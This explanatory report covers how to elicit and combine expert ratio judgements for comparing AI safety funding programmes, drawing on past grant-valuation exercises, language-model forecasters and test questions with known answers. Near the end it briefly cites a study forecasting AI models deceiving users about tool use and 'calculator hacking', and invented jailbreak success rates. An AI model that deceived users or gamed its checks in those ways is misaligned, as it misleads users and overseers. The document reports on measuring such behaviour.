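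The organisers considered asking only which project was better. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that they kept the multiplier because they didn't want to spread the money too evenly or reward teams for splitting one project into several. A funder could combine the two formats by asking for a choice on most pairs, to help establish the order, and a ratio on a few, to set the scale.

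None of this made experts keen to take part. About 20 people completed the new process in its first three months. Niemerg got the best data by far when an organiser worked through the questions with an expert, in person or on a call. That doesn't scale to thousands of software dependencies, but it is practical for a panel of ten experts and a dozen safety programmes.

### Combining experts

Once each expert has one consistent set of ratios, the organiser can combine the sets. The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because, as with the earlier answers of 4 and 1/4, it favours whichever programme the question names first. If two experts answer 10 and 1/10, the arithmetic mean is 5.05 regardless of which programme is named first, while the geometric mean is 1, meaning the programmes reduce risk equally.

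With more programmes, the arithmetic mean can invent differences that no expert believes in:

| | A:B | B:C | A:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Second expert | 1/10 | 10 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05 | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both experts think A and C remove the same amount of risk, but the arithmetic means of their A:B and B:C ratios imply that A removes about 25 times as much risk as C. If each expert's answers are consistent, the geometric means are consistent too.

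The median for A:B multiplied by the median for B:C doesn't always equal the median for A:C. If three experts put A:B at 1, 2 and 10, and B:C at 10, 2 and 1, their implied values for A:C are 10, 4 and 10. The medians are 2, 2 and 10, and 2 × 2 is not 10. But extreme answers hardly affect the median. If the highest answer in a panel of six changes from 10 to 1,000, the geometric mean more than doubles and the median stays the same. For a single pair of programmes, the median is therefore the safer headline figure, with the geometric mean reported beside it. When the number of experts is even, the organiser should take the geometric mean of the two middle answers, because their arithmetic mean would make the result depend on which programme the question names first.

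A more serious limitation is that the geometric mean may not be the ratio the funder needs, because R compares expected reductions in risk. Suppose two experts agree that incident reporting removes 10 basis points, but one thinks the audits remove 100 and the other thinks they remove 1. Their ratios are 10 and 1/10. If the funder thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the audits remove 50.5 basis points on average, and R is 5.05. Now suppose the experts agree that the audits remove 10 basis points, but disagree about whether incident reporting removes 1 or 100. Their ratios are still 10 and 1/10, but R is 10 / 50.5, or about 0.2.

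The ratios alone can't distinguish these cases, and the geometric mean of 1 is a neutral summary of both. An organiser who also has absolute estimates from each expert can average the estimated reductions for each programme and divide one average by the other. However, this gives the most influence to whoever believes in the largest effects, and it relies on absolute estimates, which experts find hardest to give. Both figures are worth calculating. If they favour different programmes, the funder should know that the choice depends on whose absolute estimates to believe.

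Organisers may also want to give some experts more weight. In a weighted geometric mean, each answer is raised to the power of its weight, the results are multiplied together, and the weights add up to 1. If one expert answers 8 and another answers 2, equal weights give 4, and weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give 8^0.75 × 2^0.25 ≈ 5.7. The weights should come from past accuracy, such as on test questions with known answers. Consistency is a poor substitute because people can be consistently wrong. Closeness to the rest of the panel is worse because it rewards average opinions, as Gasquez notes, and would give less weight to an expert who was the first to notice something. Without a record of accuracy, equal weights are easier to defend.

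### Effects of zero or less

An expert who thinks the audits do nothing gives an R of 0, which has no logarithm. If the organiser replaces the zero with a small number, the result depends heavily on which number they choose. For example, if five experts answer 4 and the sixth answers 0, the geometric mean is 2.2 when the zero is replaced with 0.1, and 1.0 when it is replaced with 0.001.

Csató and Bozóki describe a ranking of tennis players that had a similar problem, because some players had never beaten certain opponents. The researchers tried two ways of replacing the zeros, and the choice made little difference. A small positive number is a fair guess for a player with no wins in three matches, who might well win the fourth, but an expert who answers zero may actually mean zero.

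Leaving these experts out is no better, because it removes the people with the strongest opinions about one of the programmes. The median can usually include them, since it needs only the order of the answers. An expert who thinks only incident reporting helps belongs at the bottom, below every positive ratio, and one who thinks only the audits help belongs at the top. This also works if the expert thinks the other programme is harmful. An expert who thinks neither programme helps can't be placed in the order, so the organiser should report that answer separately, especially as it may be the most important one on the panel.

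### A panel of six experts

This example applies the whole procedure to an invented panel. Each expert said which programme is better and by how much, and estimated one programme's effect in basis points. The organiser calculated the other effect from the ratio, except for the sixth expert, who estimated both.

| Expert | Answer | R | Audits remove (basis points) | Incident reporting removes (basis points) |
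|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audits, 4 times as much | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Audits, 10 times as much | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Incident reporting, twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Audits, 2.5 times as much | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | Incident reporting, 5 times as much | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | Incident reporting has no effect | No finite value | 3 | 0 |

From lowest to highest, the answers are 0.2, 0.5, 2.5, 4, 10 and the sixth expert's. The middle two are 2.5 and 4, so the median is √(2.5 × 4), or about 3.2. The geometric mean of the five finite ratios is 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. It is lower than the median mainly because it leaves out the sixth expert's answer.

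The organiser can check how much the result depends on any one expert by removing each in turn, as Gasquez did with the jurors. The median then ranges from 2.5 to 4, and the geometric mean ranges from 1.0 (without the second expert) to 2.7 (without the fifth).

To show the spread, the organiser can leave out the highest and lowest answers and report that the other four range from 0.5 to 10. A standard 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from about 0.2 to 11. This includes 1, so on these answers the two interventions could reduce risk equally. Even that interval is valid only if the experts formed their opinions independently.

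The average reductions are 3.0 basis points for the audits and 2.9 for incident reporting, which makes R about 1.05. The organiser's summary to the funder could read:

*The median expert thinks that the audits remove about 3 times as much risk as incident reporting. Four of the six favour the audits and two (33%) favour incident reporting. Leaving out the highest and lowest answers, the ratios run from 0.5 to 10. One expert thinks that incident reporting has no effect. If we average the experts' estimates in basis points instead, the two programmes are almost equal, mainly because of one expert's high estimate for incident reporting.*

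That estimate is the fifth expert's 10 basis points, which is more than half of the panel's total for incident reporting. The organiser should ask about it before the funder decides. If the expert lowers it to 1 basis point and keeps the same ratio between the two interventions, the average for the audits is twice the average for incident reporting.

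## Trials with AI safety grants and field-building

Those figures did not come from a real panel, but three groups of people have given ratios for work on AI safety or closely related research. Sempere ran two of the exercises in 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander ran the third in 2024. Participants put values on documents, grants and people but did not measure risk reduction, so a funder can't use their numbers to learn which programmes work. Their answers do show how knowledgeable people handle this kind of question.

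### Fifteen research documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), Sempere had six effective altruism researchers each spend an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. A web tool showed two documents at a time, and the researcher entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. The tool chose the pairs with a sorting procedure that rules out contradictions about which document is more valuable, so it could reveal contradictions only about how much more valuable.

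To turn the answers into values, Sempere gave one paper a value of 1 and calculated every other document's ratio to it along each chain of comparisons that moved only up or only down the ranking. Each document's value was the geometric mean of its ratios. For example, ratios of 60, 20 and 25 give a value of about 31.

The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents but not on how much more valuable one document was than another. One researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude from the least valuable document to the most valuable. Another's spanned 12.6, and the average was 7.6. If the second researcher's scale were the first's stretched evenly in orders of magnitude, a pair that the first rated at 10 to 1 would be about 300 to 1 for the second.

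Such ratios are more plausible than they look. In the comments on *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, one person defended valuing *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the dangers of advanced AI, 10¹¹ times as highly as a short wiki entry. The commenter reasoned that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered an issue at least 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points. All three factors are guesses, and if each is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high. Two $10 million safety programmes should also differ far less in value than a famous book and a wiki entry.

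When the organiser combines the answers using the geometric mean, whoever uses the widest range has the most influence. Suppose the researcher with the narrow range prefers one document by 10 to 1, and the researcher with the wide range prefers the other by 300 to 1. Each preference is equally strong by that person's own standard, but the combined estimate favours the second researcher's document by √(300/10), or about 5.5 to 1. A commenter proposed rescaling everyone's values to the same spread. That would equalise their influence, but it would also discard their opinions about how much the documents differ, which is the reason for asking for ratios instead of a ranking.

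Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One rated document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which makes M worth 400 times as much as J. When asked to compare M with J directly, the same person said M was worth 33 times as much. The researcher with the widest range took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but the ratio for one pair was still 10 when worked out one way and 50,000 when worked out another.

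The ratio of M to J changed twelvefold. If an expert's ratio for the audits and incident reporting could change as much, an answer of 4 would be compatible with anything from 1/3 to 48. The errors would probably be smaller for two similar programmes, but the example is a reason to check before relying on a single answer.

Some of the noise came from the instructions, which left participants unsure what "value" meant, including whether it covered only what would not have happened without the document. One researcher valued their own forum post much more highly than the other participants did, but gave another of their own pieces one of the lower ratings. A participant later commented that they had little intuition for the impact of research without thinking about it deeply, because so much depends on unlikely events, such as a paper persuading one particular funder. They added that this might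 just be an excuse for their poor answers.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a unit of research value. Forecasters could then have predicted how the group would value each new project, and funders could have paid accordingly. Because of the inconsistencies, Sempere decided to improve the method first. Sempere also estimated that these six people would eventually influence several million dollars of grants, and guessed that other funders in effective altruism were just as inconsistent.

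### Nine grants, valued in different ways

In September 2022, Sempere tried again with nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. The grants included $1,135,000 for research fellowships, $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and $100,000 for research on machine learning security at Stanford. The six participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement Sempere trusted, and at least four had also compared the documents. They had an easier task than the funder choosing between audits and incident reporting, because they could look back on four years of results.

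Participants first compared pairs of grants in the web tool, this time giving ranges instead of single numbers. Then they filled in a tree of estimates, valuing each grant as a multiple of a reference grant in the same category, and each reference grant as a multiple of one year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Sempere asked some participants how much existential risk a year of Christiano's work removes. One said 0.03%, or 3 basis points if we read it as an absolute reduction. A grant worth four months of Christiano's work would then remove 1 basis point. This was the closest any of the three exercises came to estimating risk reduction.

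The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five participants and nine grants yielded 45 pairs of 90% ranges, and 19 of those pairs did not overlap. One participant had six non-overlapping pairs, while another had only one. If someone makes two independent estimates with well-calibrated 90% ranges of equal width, and the errors are normally distributed, the ranges should fail to overlap only about 2% of the time.

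Some of the misses may have occurred because Sempere combined the comparisons with geometric means, which failed when a range included negative values. The ranges may also have been too narrow because participants were thinking about expected values. A commenter on the experiment gave the example of a research direction with an 80% chance of being useless. It is unclear whether someone who believes this should multiply the whole range by 0.2 or give a wider range with most of the probability near zero.

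One participant's raw answers show another cause. This participant rated the fellowships as 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as a grant to Ought, a research organisation, and the Oxford grant as 20 to 50 times as valuable as the fellowships. Those answers imply that the Oxford grant is worth thousands of times as much as the Ought grant, but when comparing the two directly, the participant again answered 100 to 1,000. They gave this range in four of their 20 comparisons, perhaps to mean "vastly better".

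Here, as with documents M and J, the direct answer was smaller than the product of the steps. This would happen if people compressed very large ratios more than moderate ones. Two examples can't establish a pattern, especially since both stand out for being inconsistent. Still, an organiser whose list includes very unequal programmes could also ask about an intermediate one and compare the direct answer with the product of the steps.

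### Agreement after an hour's discussion

After seeing both sets of estimates, each participant gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant and 21.2% to a pair of scholarships, a ratio of 3.3. About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour. Participants then divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants, again giving ranges. This time the group mostly agreed. Many participants gave most of the value to one grant and almost none to several others, though they disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

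For the Oxford grant, one participant's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The other five ranges had lower limits between −16 and 48 and upper limits between 54 and 233, so all six include the values from 48 to 54. But overlap is a lenient test of agreement, because a range as wide as the first would overlap with almost any answer.

Sempere suggests that people may have agreed because they learned the same facts from each other and rationally reached the same view, or because they gave in to social pressure. Even deference could improve the estimates if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, partly because of Aumann's agreement theorem. According to this theorem, rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. But people who agree can still be wrong,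 since they may all be deferring to the same mistaken colleague.

Some evidence points to shared knowledge. One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, which should have weakened the social pressure, but their range for the Oxford grant still overlapped with all the others. Another participant thought the agreement came from common sense, as people moved points from one grant to another. This second participant had been very surprised by their own combined results from the paired comparisons and become sceptical of the method.

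The argument that social pressure had an effect rests on how people tend to behave in groups. After the document exercise, a commenter had proposed this kind of discussion, arguing that people often disagree because one of them knows a crucial fact, such as how few buyers of a book read it. The commenter conceded that discussion helps less when some participants are more persuasive, more compliant or higher in status than others. Someone else pointed to research suggesting that people who share reviews give more weight to each other's criticism than to praise, which can make funding more cautious. Sempere's participants already knew the organiser, and probably one another, so they may have been unusually frank or unusually keen to agree.

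The change of format could also have produced much of the agreement. In the web tool, a participant could easily make one grant 10,000 times as valuable as another, but few people will write 0.01 when dividing 100 points, so the new format pushed everyone towards a similar spread. Comparing the answers before and after the discussion doesn't show whether the format was responsible, because participants accidentally gave means the first time and medians the second.

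Everyone had also read the same briefing, in which Sempere summarised the grants and gave some subjective opinions. Sempere was not very worried about anchoring, arguing that it may not matter as long as the result is accurate. A reader objected that the opinions would seem accurate to the person who wrote them. Sempere would now stick more closely to facts and encourage participants to form their own judgements before seeing anyone else's.

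Because so many things changed at once, the experiment can't separate the effects of knowledge from those of pressure. Sempere suggests having another group estimate the values independently. An organiser with six experts could do this by splitting the panel into two groups that never speak to each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first group begins with ratios of 0.5, 4 and 10 for the audits and incident reporting, and the second with 0.2, 2.5 and 8. If both groups settle near 4 after separate discussions, they have probably found the same good reasons. If one settles on 8 and the other on 0.5, each has probably followed its most persuasive member. In either case, experts should write their final answers privately.

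### The price of an alignment researcher

Alexander reached more people by asking blog readers with experience of AI alignment, and especially of grantmaking, to fill in a form. Respondents valued each item as a multiple of one extra technical alignment researcher, of the kind who graduates from a training programme. One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median of the 50 usable responses was eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

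This price reflects what respondents thought a grantmaker could achieve, not what it costs to train someone. If they had expected the grantmaker to achieve half as much with the $1 million, the money would have been worth four researchers, and the price of a researcher would have doubled to $250,000. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Alexander rounds the figure to $100,000 and warns that the median comes from a wide range of answers.

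Readers worked out what the other medians implied, and here are some of their exchange rates converted into researchers and dollars:

| Item | Worth in extra researchers | At $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |
| Improving one big company's safety policies by 5 percentage points | 20 | $2.5 million |
| An extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
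| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| A good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Mass protests | 0.8 | $100,000 |
| A typical policy person | 0.7 | $90,000 |

The reader who calculated most of these rates thought that a couple of them were badly wrong, but declined to say which. The top row attracted the strongest objection. One critic, who admitted to being biased, pointed out that the US government can bind every leading AI company, spends $6 trillion a year and has the world's most powerful military. The critic thought that respondents had greatly overrated the alignment community by comparison. Alexander mostly agreed but offered a defence: the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so perhaps a good grantmaker really could improve policy that much with $8 million. Another reader asked what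 evidence there was of their influence. (The wording of "5 percentage points" was also in dispute.)

One commenter was surprised that respondents valued a think tank at the United Nations so far below one in the United States. The commenter thought the UN think tank would be the first of its kind and probably necessary for international coordination, whereas many American think tanks were already working on AI. The commenter also considered the typical policy person badly underqualified and the extraordinary one overqualified, and would value someone with solid government experience but no special connections more highly than ten typical ones.

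Some of the odd rates may come from the arithmetic rather than the respondents' beliefs. Each rate divides one median by another, so it may not match any respondent's opinion. The ratio of 3.25 between US policy and company policy is particularly doubtful because Alexander added the company item after some people had already responded, so the two medians come from different groups.

Alexander also compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience, and tried giving more weight to people who were more experienced or whom Alexander trusted more. Neither made an interesting difference to the results. This slightly eases the worry that experts favour their own field, but readers of the same blog may share the same assumptions whatever their jobs.

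### Quick ratios or explicit models

Sempere concluded that quick ratios might be useful for rapid evaluations, minor decisions and finding out where people disagree. For weighty decisions, Sempere recommends modelling the steps through which a programme reduces risk. Critics can challenge a model's inputs one at a time, but they can't tell from a ratio of 4 which assumption to challenge. Sempere had also become convinced that people can estimate reductions in existential risk directly, though at some expense.

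Estimating quick ratios takes far less time than building a causal model for every small grant. The grants exercise took everyone involved a combined 20 to 40 hours, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere guessed that effective altruist funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that evaluating them all this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff. One reader preferred in-depth evaluations of whole organisations, which would make shallow estimates of every grant unnecessary.

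Explicit models can also be badly wrong. When Sempere replaced the single numbers in the GovAI pathway estimate with ranges, the estimated risk reduction rose from 8.1 to 52 basis points. A critic found the original estimate too optimistic and complained that it left out field-building, the main way the critic expected GovAI to have an effect. An expert giving a quick ratio can account for such a pathway without having to describe it.

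A more recent defence of explicit estimates, *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026), converts every donation into one unit, a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future for each $5 billion spent. Its author thinks most people are so bad at making these estimates that their conclusions will mostly reflect their errors. Even the author's own illustrative scores are not directly comparable. A $50 million political fund for AI safety scores 5, averaged over the whole fund, while extra money for existing AI safety non-profits scores 1 for the next dollar. The author warns that average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times marginal cost-effectiveness, so the next dollar could easily do less good in the fund than at the non-profits, rather than five times as much.

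The author also calculates how large the ratio between two programmes' scores must be to give reasonable confidence that one is better. Suppose each score is the product of four independent inputs, and each input has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. Each score then has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3^√4, or about 1.7, and the ratio of two such scores has a 50% chance of being within a factor of about 2.1. A programme that scores 2.1 times as high as another therefore has a 75% chance of being better. If the two programmes share two of the inputs, those cancel, and a ratio of 1.7 gives the same 75% chance. For this reason, the author recommends narrow comparisons where possible, despite generally favouring absolute estimates.

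Sempere also argues that ratios may be a good way to report results, even if they are a poor way to question people quickly. Estimates in absolute units change whenever somebody changes the unit or decides that the future is larger or smaller than they thought, while the ratios may stay much the same.

Ratios also preserve information that separate ranges lose. Suppose a model finds that the audits remove 8 basis points of risk and incident reporting removes 2 if AI companies cooperate, but only 0.8 and 0.2 if they don't. A funder who sees "0.8 to 8" for the audits and "0.2 to 2" for incident reporting might think that either programme could turn out better. In fact the audits remove four times as much risk in both cases, and a report that includes the ratio makes this obvious. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

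A few dozen hours of experts' time costs very little compared with $10 million. Quick ratios are still a sensible place to begin, but if a decision of that size depends on a ratio that an expert produced in a few minutes, the funder should pay for a model before spending the money.

### Language models as estimators

Language models have made such estimates much cheaper. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) describes how FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, used its system on 18 AI safety proposals. The system forecast each proposal's success if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per proposal, and the system made an average of 78 searches per proposal.

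FutureSearch forecast uptake rather than risk reduction. For each proposal, it asked whether some outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the test was whether 250 members of the European Parliament or of parliaments in G7 countries other than the United States would be listed on its public statements. The forecast was 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. Forecasting at several funding levels helps show diminishing returns, since the first $250,000 adds 15 percentage points and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

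These gains can't be turned into a risk-reduction ratio. Full funding raised the forecast by 31 percentage points for ControlAI and 3 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, but that doesn't make ControlAI ten times as effective. The two outcomes have different effects on risk, and the gains depend on how hard FutureSearch made each test. Tarbell's forecast was already 78% without a donation, so it could not have risen by more than 22 points. ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying names, and if the target had been 150, a donation would probably have made much less difference. FutureSearch cautions that the order of its list doesn't show which proposals are most worthy.

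The company also gave three of the proposals to a general-purpose AI agent, Claude Code, with the same background and instructions. Here are the two systems' forecasts if the donor gives nothing:

| Proposal | FutureSearch | Claude Code | Gain from full funding, according to FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% | 31 points |
| Transluce (tools for examining AI models) | 21% | 25% | 10 points |
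| GPAI Policy Lab (methods for verifying how developers train AI) | 11% | 28% | 16 points |

The two systems' estimates for the GPAI Policy Lab differed by more than the whole estimated effect of $2.47 million. Each system found information that the other missed. Claude Code accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but also found that the GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sat on a scientific panel advising on the European Union's AI Act. FutureSearch is confident in its system because the system has outperformed general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions.

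Other tools produce scores instead of probabilities. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced a system that uses language models to search the internet for evidence about a grant proposal and rate it from 0 to 10 on criteria the user chooses. Like experts' ratings, these scores don't show how many times more one project reduces risk than another. The system can also imitate a particular grantmaker's opinions. One commenter on the announcement tried the system on an applicant they knew and got a surprisingly low score. It had deducted points because it found no information about the team's background, although the proposal contained plenty. Nottingham expected the tool to be useful mainly for finding promising projects to examine more closely.

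Researchers usually compare language models with people by measuring how much they agree. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, reports early results for 55 papers in *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of human reviewers. But a correlation can be high even when one set of ratings is squeezed into far too narrow a range, so this result doesn't show whether a model can judge how many times better one paper is than another.

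Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a similar test on funding proposals. An AI system ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The benchmark was how well reviewers' rankings had matched Stanford's funding decisions over four years, so a system that reproduced the university's past mistakes would do well.

*Most impactful posts on Effective Altruism Forum from 13th* describes a small project that resembles Sempere's document exercise. The project used Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the inputs to a formula for each post's expected benefit per character, so that readers wouldn't overlook important posts. Dividing by length makes sense for a busy reader, but it would penalise a long and valuable report.

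Language models can also write the explicit models that Sempere considered too expensive for small grants. *Introducing Squiggle AI* presents a tool that does this in Squiggle, the programming language Sempere used to calculate with ranges. If a first draft costs almost nothing, the main expense is having someone who knows the field check the structure and inputs, so it becomes reasonable to build models for much smaller decisions.

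An organiser comparing the audits with incident reporting could have a language model answer the draft questions a hundred times before any expert sees them. Half the runs could name the audits first, and half could use the tipping-point question instead of the explicit one. If the answers change with the order or format, or if the model's reasons describe different programmes on different runs, the organiser can improve the page that describes the programmes. A hundred runs of one model should not count as a hundred experts, though, because they share the same training and probably many mistakes.

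## Checking ratio judgements against known outcomes

Nobody can observe how much catastrophic risk a programme removed, so the ratios can't be checked directly, whether they come from experts or from language models. The same problem affects the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of how much safeguards lower the risk of an epidemic in 2028. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes the problem this way: feedback is slow, and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

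The organiser can still ask the same experts related questions whose answers can be checked. The best such test so far is a set of forecasts about a laboratory trial.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. 76 randomly chosen participants could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading language models of the time. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

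Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | Forecast ratio divided by measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 1.7 |
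| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | |

The superforecasters estimated the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, but the virologists' ratio was the most accurate of the three. They overestimated the success rates of both groups of novices, by factors of 4.6 and 7.7, and much of that error cancelled when one rate was divided by the other.

This is weak evidence that virologists are the best people to ask for ratios. The ratios were calculated from group medians, so the typical virologist's own ratio may not have been 1.33. A high baseline also limits the ratio. Someone who expects 30% of novices to succeed without AI can't give a ratio above 3.3, because no more than 100% can succeed with it, while someone who expects 8% can give a ratio as high as 12.5. The virologists' ratio may therefore have been more accurate partly because they overestimated the baseline. Someone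 who knew no biology and guessed that AI would make no difference would have given a ratio of 1, which is closer to the actual ratio than any group's.

The measured ratio is very uncertain because only four people succeeded with AI and five without it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which contains all three forecast ratios. The trial is a better test of the forecast success rates. A standard 95% interval for the rate with AI runs from about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high.

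To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to all five tasks in the trial, not just the core three. This put the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. By that estimate, the virologists were almost exactly right and the guess of "no difference" was too low. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that the numbers are so small that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result. The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain too, since none of those that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

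The overestimate of AI's effect fits a wider pattern. The trial's planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a ratio of 2.1. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 social science projects and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate, and the more confident ones were less accurate. Still, the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well.

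The forecasters were comparing an intervention with nothing, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict compression. Overestimating both programmes' effects by the same factor leaves R unchanged.

Accuracy about the trial was also only weakly related to estimates of the larger risk. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The 15 most accurate people had given a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample, a small gap given how widely individuals differed. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled. So a ratio measured in a laboratory may be much larger than the ratio of risks it leads to, and an expert who judges the first well could still misjudge the second.

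### Writing test questions

One trial lets an organiser ask experts about only one ratio, and the organiser can't commission ten more. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It is cheaper to use effects that other people have measured and the experts haven't yet seen.

Evaluations of safeguards come closest to the funder's question when they test a model with no safeguard, with safeguard A and with safeguard B. In an invented example, attackers get a harmful answer on 40% of attempts against the unprotected model, 10% with A and 30% with B. A reduces the success rate by 30 percentage points and B by 10, so the correct answer to "How many times as many successful attacks does A prevent as B?" is 3, a ratio of the same form as R.

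The evaluation must be large enough to estimate the ratio reliably. With 1,000 attempts in each condition, the 95% interval for B's reduction runs from about 6 to 14 points. With 100 attempts, it runs from about −3 to 23. Because B's reduction is the denominator and this interval includes zero, the smaller evaluation would barely constrain the true ratio.

Developers' records of how their models behave in use are another source of known outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They gave the new model old conversations to continue, counted the misbehaviour, and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. An organiser could ask experts to predict the ratio of the new model's rate to the old model's for each kind of misbehaviour,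 such as deceiving users about its use of tools.

Williams and colleagues' results also show why a test needs a simple baseline. Their forecasts were closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Experts whose answers to the test questions are no more accurate than assuming the two quantities are equal haven't shown that they know anything about the ratios.

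According to *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), a good test question should require the same knowledge as the main questions and use the same format. It should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that no expert could form a view, and ideally it should concern the future. At least two people who know the field should review it. To cover the knowledge its main questions require, this funder would need to ask about auditing and about reporting or monitoring, since a test made up entirely of jailbreaking results would mostly reward people who study jailbreaking.

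The person who writes the questions should work from a study's plan, not its results, because wording can give the answer away. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested language models on questions built only from registrations and protocols, and an audit checked that the main findings had not leaked into them. The organiser should also choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because picking those with striking results afterwards will reward experts who always give large ratios.

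Some organisers will want to pay for accuracy. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which experts forecast a ratio, the time that programmers would take with AI divided by the time without it. Each expert could earn up to

$50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast)²)

with a minimum of zero. If the true ratio is 1, someone who answers 2 earns nothing, but someone who answers 0.5 earns $37.50, although both are wrong by a factor of two. Using base-10 logarithms of the two ratios instead would cost each of them about $4.50.

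### Scoring ten answers

On a logarithmic scale, the error is the distance between the logarithm of the estimate and the logarithm of the measured ratio. It is easier to read as a factor, the larger of estimate/measured and measured/estimate. Williams and colleagues use this factor, which they call symmetric multiplicative error. Their worst forecast was for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

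If a safeguard stops every attack in a test, the attack success rate is zero and a ratio of rates may be impossible to calculate. Williams and colleagues handle zeros by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials, so 0 out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101.

Here is an invented expert's performance on ten test questions.

| Question | Best estimate | 90% interval | Measured ratio | Wrong by a factor of | Inside the interval? |
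|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 to 6 | 12 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 to 10 | 20 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 to 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.25 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 2 to 8 | 10 | 2.5 | No |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2 | 0.6 | 2 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 to 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1 to 6 | 5 | 2 | Yes |

The expert's answers were off by a factor of 2.1 on average (geometric mean). Always answering 1 would have been off by a factor of 4.3, so the expert has some knowledge of these ratios. But the estimates are compressed. Where the measured ratio was 10 or more, the expert answered 3, 5 and 4. Fitting the power law for compression to all ten answers gives a k of about 0.54. The fitted curve predicts an answer of about 3.4 when the true ratio is 10.

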